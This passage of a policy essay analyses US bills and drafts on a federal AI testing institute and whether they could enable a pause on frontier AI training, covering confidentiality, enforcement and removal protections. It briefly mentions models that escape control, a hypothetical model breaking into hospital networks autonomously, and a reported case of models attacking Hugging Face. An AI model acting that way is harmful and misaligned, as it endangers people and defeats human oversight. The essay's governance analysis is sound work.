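H.R. 9363 and the draft would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would be a real gain for an institute that had little part in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

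Both texts also have a confidentiality clause that could seriously undermine a call for a pause. The center could not publish any information a company supplied for testing without the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.

Suppose a company hands over an unreleased model, and the institute finds that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. Under H.R. 9363, the director could publish the evaluation if he thought it appropriate. But the company could argue that the result reveals information it had supplied in confidence, and refuse its consent. If the government then ordered the company to stop training, the company could argue that officials had based the order on evidence the law forbade them to use. A court might reject both arguments, since a test result isn't quite the same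 as information a company provides, but a ruling would probably take months.

The clause makes sense for voluntary testing, because companies will share more information if they know nobody will use it against them. But for a pause, the clause could leave the institute worse off than it is without a statute.

### Could anyone halt a training run?

The Great American AI Act draft defines a large frontier developer as a company that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a licensed outside auditor to check its work twice a year. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a model that helps build a weapon,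 carries out a cyberattack or escapes control.

If an auditor found that an earlier clean report was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the center. Its report to the center would have to assess whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe. The company would then have seven days to respond and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the audit rules. Nobody in this process could order the company to stop training.

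The attorney general could seek a pause indirectly, by asking a court to make a developer follow its own plan. If the developer had promised in that plan to stop training once a model reached a certain capability, a judge could order it to keep the promise. But as under California's law, a developer could leave the promise out or change its plan.

State attorneys general could bring such cases too, but a federal case over the same violations would block or suspend theirs. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and pursue it slowly. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, including any that required a pause.

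The American AI Security Act covers the release of models but not their training. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a president who wanted it released would only have to make sure that the review finished late. A company might also train a model and use it for its own research without any review, unless the regulations counted internal use as deployment. The EU's AI Office has a similar gap in its powers.

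The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to creating a power to pause. Obernolte and Trahan built it from the safety provisions of their draft and introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists a new section on emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

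Development includes training, so this power would cover a training run in progress. But it falls short of a commitment to pause. The secretary, whom the president can fire, would decide whether to use it. The order would apply to a particular developer, while a pause has to bind all of them. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one, and an institute would want to call a pause before the danger was that close.

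Supporters of regulation have found other weaknesses in the act. An article on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the official in charge could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power than that, the act would not cover those models.

Trahan has proposed changes that would address part of this. On 19 November she outlined an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department, with officials who could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Such an order might come earlier than an emergency suspension.

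Other members of Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow existing models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. The ban would not be a pause because it would have no terms for ending.

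Companies could also arrange a pause among themselves if antitrust law allowed it. Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption for companies that coordinate to delay the training or release of AI in order to reduce security risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A president could not easily cancel such an agreement, but it would bind only the companies that chose to join.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

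None of the four proposals is known to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate. According to the tracking site BillTrack50, the last recorded action on S. 3952 was the Senate's order for a corrected printing on 19 March.

Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine the parts for a vote in December. H.R. 9363, which covers the same center, also went to the Science Committee.

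The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan was still rewriting it at the end of November and had not released the full text. The American AI Security Act was introduced less than eight weeks before the end of the current Congress, and two House committees still had to consider it.

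The best remaining chance for any of them this year is the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, often with unrelated measures attached. Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 that way. Lau and colleagues describe a push in November to add stricter chip export controls to this year's bill. It isn't clear whether the bill will include the institute.

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the committees will have to start over. Democrats will then control both houses, so they may prefer writing stronger bills to accepting the compromises they negotiated in the minority. They will still need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most laws require in the Senate. Trump can veto whatever passes. In September he dismissed the AI companies' own calls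 for slower development and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

This makes a modest law more likely than a strong one before 2029. A president gives up very little by signing a bill that names the institute but gives it no power over anyone.

### How a statutory body can stop working

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office had a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Some conservatives came to see it as hostile, partly because of its critical studies of Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

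Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law, and its supporters have tried several times to restore its funding. Congress closed it with a single decision in a spending bill, and no member had to defend a vote to abolish it. Congress could close an institute with a $20 million budget just as easily, and H.R. 9363 would not prevent that.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) shows what a president can do to an agency with both a statute and funding. John F. Kennedy created it in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998. At the start of 2025, it had more than 10,000 staff.

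On his first day back in office, Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days. Within weeks officials had closed the agency's headquarters and put most of its staff on leave, and by March they had cancelled more than 80 percent of its programs. A federal judge found that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court put his order on hold. The State Department took over what was left on 1 July, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law.

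The courts were too slow to save USAID. Even if a judge had later ruled for the agency on every point, by then its specialists would have taken other jobs and its contractors closed their projects. The institute is far smaller and its staff could find new work faster, so a few weeks of forced leave might disable it.

The Republican majorities in Congress also did not defend USAID, and in July 2025 they voted to take back billions of dollars of foreign aid. A statute gives legislators the right to object when a president dismantles an agency, but they have to be willing to use it. The Democratic majorities that take office in January would be more likely to defend an AI institute.

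### Who could protect the director?

Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Federal Trade Commission to follow his policies, so in 1933 he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member. The law allowed dismissal only for cause. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the salary he had lost.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission investigated for Congress and judged cases somewhat like a court, so its members were not simply the president's assistants. The Court began to narrow that ruling well before 2026. In 2020 it held that Congress could not stop the president from firing at will the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had broad powers over private companies.

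In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the same trade commission, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. Her case became *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overturned the 1935 ruling in June 2026. As a result, the president can probably dismiss at will anyone who could order AI companies to stop.

A director who only tests models and publishes results might still get some protection from dismissal. Courts have long treated officials appointed by a department head differently from those appointed by a president, and in 1886 the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of officials appointed by a department head. The *Slaughter* ruling did not clearly end Congress's power to do so. Congress could try a law that lets the commerce secretary dismiss the institute's director only for misconduct or incompetence.

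A determined president could get around such a rule by replacing the secretary. Richard Nixon did something similar in October 1973 to remove Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Justice Department rules protected Cox from dismissal except for extraordinary impropriety. The attorney general resigned rather than fire him, the deputy also refused and left, and the next official in line fired him. The public reaction contributed to Nixon's resignation. A rule like this can make interference visible and politically damaging, which is more protection than Collin Burns had at the institute.

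Requiring the government to give reasons is a weaker safeguard. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation before removing an inspector general, the official who looks for waste and abuse inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without that notice. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

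The American AI Security Act would use the NSA, but this would not avoid the problem, because the president can dismiss the NSA's director. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from that post in April 2025 and gave no public explanation.

Congress could remove the testers from the president's control by moving them into the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can start the removal process. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that such an official cannot exercise executive power, so an institute there could call for a pause but could not order one. It would also depend on Congress for funding, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, but the White House would have no authority to delay its reports. None of the four proposals takes this approach.

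### What would a statute add?

The best argument for a statute is that a president would need another statute to abolish the institute. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end fits this, even if the statute itself explains only part of the difference. A president could still leave the institute in place but unable to do much of its work.

A statute would also let staff plan ahead. An office that might disappear after the next election has little to offer testers whom AI companies would pay far more. H.R. 9363 would authorize funding through 2032 and let the secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. These provisions might improve the quality of a decision about a pause more than anything else in the bill.

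A third advantage is that federal courts can order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but only if the law requires that specific action. A judge could enforce a law under which the institute "shall publish its conclusions within 14 days", but could do very little under H.R. 9363, which says the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". Someone would also need the right to sue, and a developer that had lost money by stopping would have a better claim to that right than a worried citizen.

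The invented numbers from the earlier model of a developer's choice show how far this goes. For an executive-created body, the chances were 0.9 for keeping its mandate, 0.7 for making the call and 0.5 for enforcement, and the developer needed a product of at least 0.6. Suppose that H.R. 9363 raised the first chance to 0.98 and left the others alone:

0.98 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.343

The developer would carry on. If the FRONTIER Act's emergency power also raised the chance of enforcement to 0.8, the result would be 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.55, which is still too low to change the developer's decision. The institute would also need more freedom to decide for itself.

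### Reasons not to rely on one

A statute can make a weak mandate hard to change. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Todd Young, presents the new version of S. 3952 as reflecting the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The bill makes the center's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices. A later president who wanted the institute to warn the public would have to work around that text or ask Congress to change it. Without a statute, the president could quickly restore the original mission.

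The end dates in two of the texts weaken the main argument for a statute. If Congress had passed the Great American AI Act in December 2026, its center would expire in December 2029, during the first year of the next presidential term. Opponents would not need the votes to abolish it, because they could block its renewal. The commerce secretary could then keep the office open under NIST's general powers, the same basis it has now.

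A president can also decline to enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, two days before it took effect. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the reprieve while he arranged a sale. The law had support from both parties, a fixed deadline and large fines, but it kept TikTok off American phones only briefly.

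If Congress passed a pause law and the president chose not to enforce it, the companies that obeyed would lose their lead. Courts would be unlikely to compel enforcement, because they rarely review an agency's decision not to act against someone. Congress could reduce this risk by letting developers sue each other for violations, as the Clean Air Act has let private citizens sue polluters since 1970. An AI company that had stopped training would have the money and the motive to sue a rival that had not.

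Another risk is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. H.R. 9363 would require the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standards, and the draft would pay for part of its center with developers' fees. Both provisions are defensible, since the companies know the technology best and would find it hard to withhold compulsory fees as punishment. But the companies already have a good deal of influence. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws in New York and Illinois, and the journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that their involvement would reduce industry resistance to a federal law based on those laws. A pause law that developers had helped write might be easier to pass and to obey, but it might also set the threshold for a pause so high that no model would ever reach it.

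These objections apply to particular bills more than to statutes in general. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States became much more powerful once Congress gave it authority over companies. Non-enforcement is the hardest of these objections to address, because the Constitution puts the president in charge of carrying out the laws.

### Should one government bind the next?

Some people object to any commitment that outlasts an election. If voters choose a president who promises faster AI development, it seems undemocratic for his predecessor's commitments to prevent it. Thomas Jefferson took this view to an extreme in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that every law should expire after 19 years.

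The usual reply is that an ordinary law binds a new government only until that government repeals it. Tax rates and pollution limits also outlast the people who voted for them, and few would call that undemocratic. Repeal requires a public vote by legislators, so voters can see who wanted to lift the restriction and ask why. An informal instruction to an institute to keep its results quiet gives voters much less say than a statute does.

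This reply works better in Britain than in the United States. A British government with a solid majority can repealalmost any law within months. An American president needs the support of both houses of Congress, usually including 60 senators, to repeal one, so a party that had clearly won an election might be unable to undo a pause its opponents had enacted.

The objection is also stronger against some parts of a commitment than others. A duty to publish test results leaves the new government free to respond to them as it likes, so it is hard to see what democratic right the duty takes away. The objection has more force against an order that stops an industry for a year, especially if the new president campaigned against the order.

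Congress could meet the objection by letting the president override a pause call, but only through a signed public order that gave the reasons and released every developer at the same time. The president would then answer to voters for the decision. A pause would be less certain to last, but a company that stopped would face less risk of what it has most reason to fear, that its rivals quietly carry on while it waits.

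### What a pause law would need

A developer would probably want at least seven provisions before relying on a promised pause. The table shows which of them each proposal contains.

| Provision | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute must publish its conclusion by a deadline | No | No | No, only summaries of audits | None announced |
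| Limits on dismissing the director | No | No | No | None announced |
| Money that needs no yearly vote | No | No | Yes, from fees | None announced |
| Compulsory access to models in training | No | No | For outside auditors | Only before release |
| Power to stop training at every developer | No | No | No | No |
| Stated terms for ending a pause | No | No | No | Only a deadline for each review |
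| Developers can sue a rival that carries on | No | No | No | None announced |

H.R. 9363 and S. 3952, the two bills that would do most to secure the institute's legal existence, contain none of the seven, so passing either one should not change a developer's expectations much. Their sponsors did not set out to write a pause law.

The FRONTIER Act would supply part of the fifth provision by letting the secretary suspend one developer at a time. He could in principle suspend every company on the same day if he could show that each posed an imminent risk. That would be difficult, because companies behind the leader are usually less dangerous. A pause that stopped only the leader would give its competitors an advantage.

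Some of the provisions would cost little money. Congress could change "may" to "shall" in the publication clause of H.R. 9363 and let the institute announce, without the company's consent, that a model had crossed a threshold, as long as it kept the technical details secret. Developers might then hesitate to submit their models voluntarily, so legislators would probably have to make testing compulsory as well. The bill would then place a duty on some very rich companies and would be much harder to pass.
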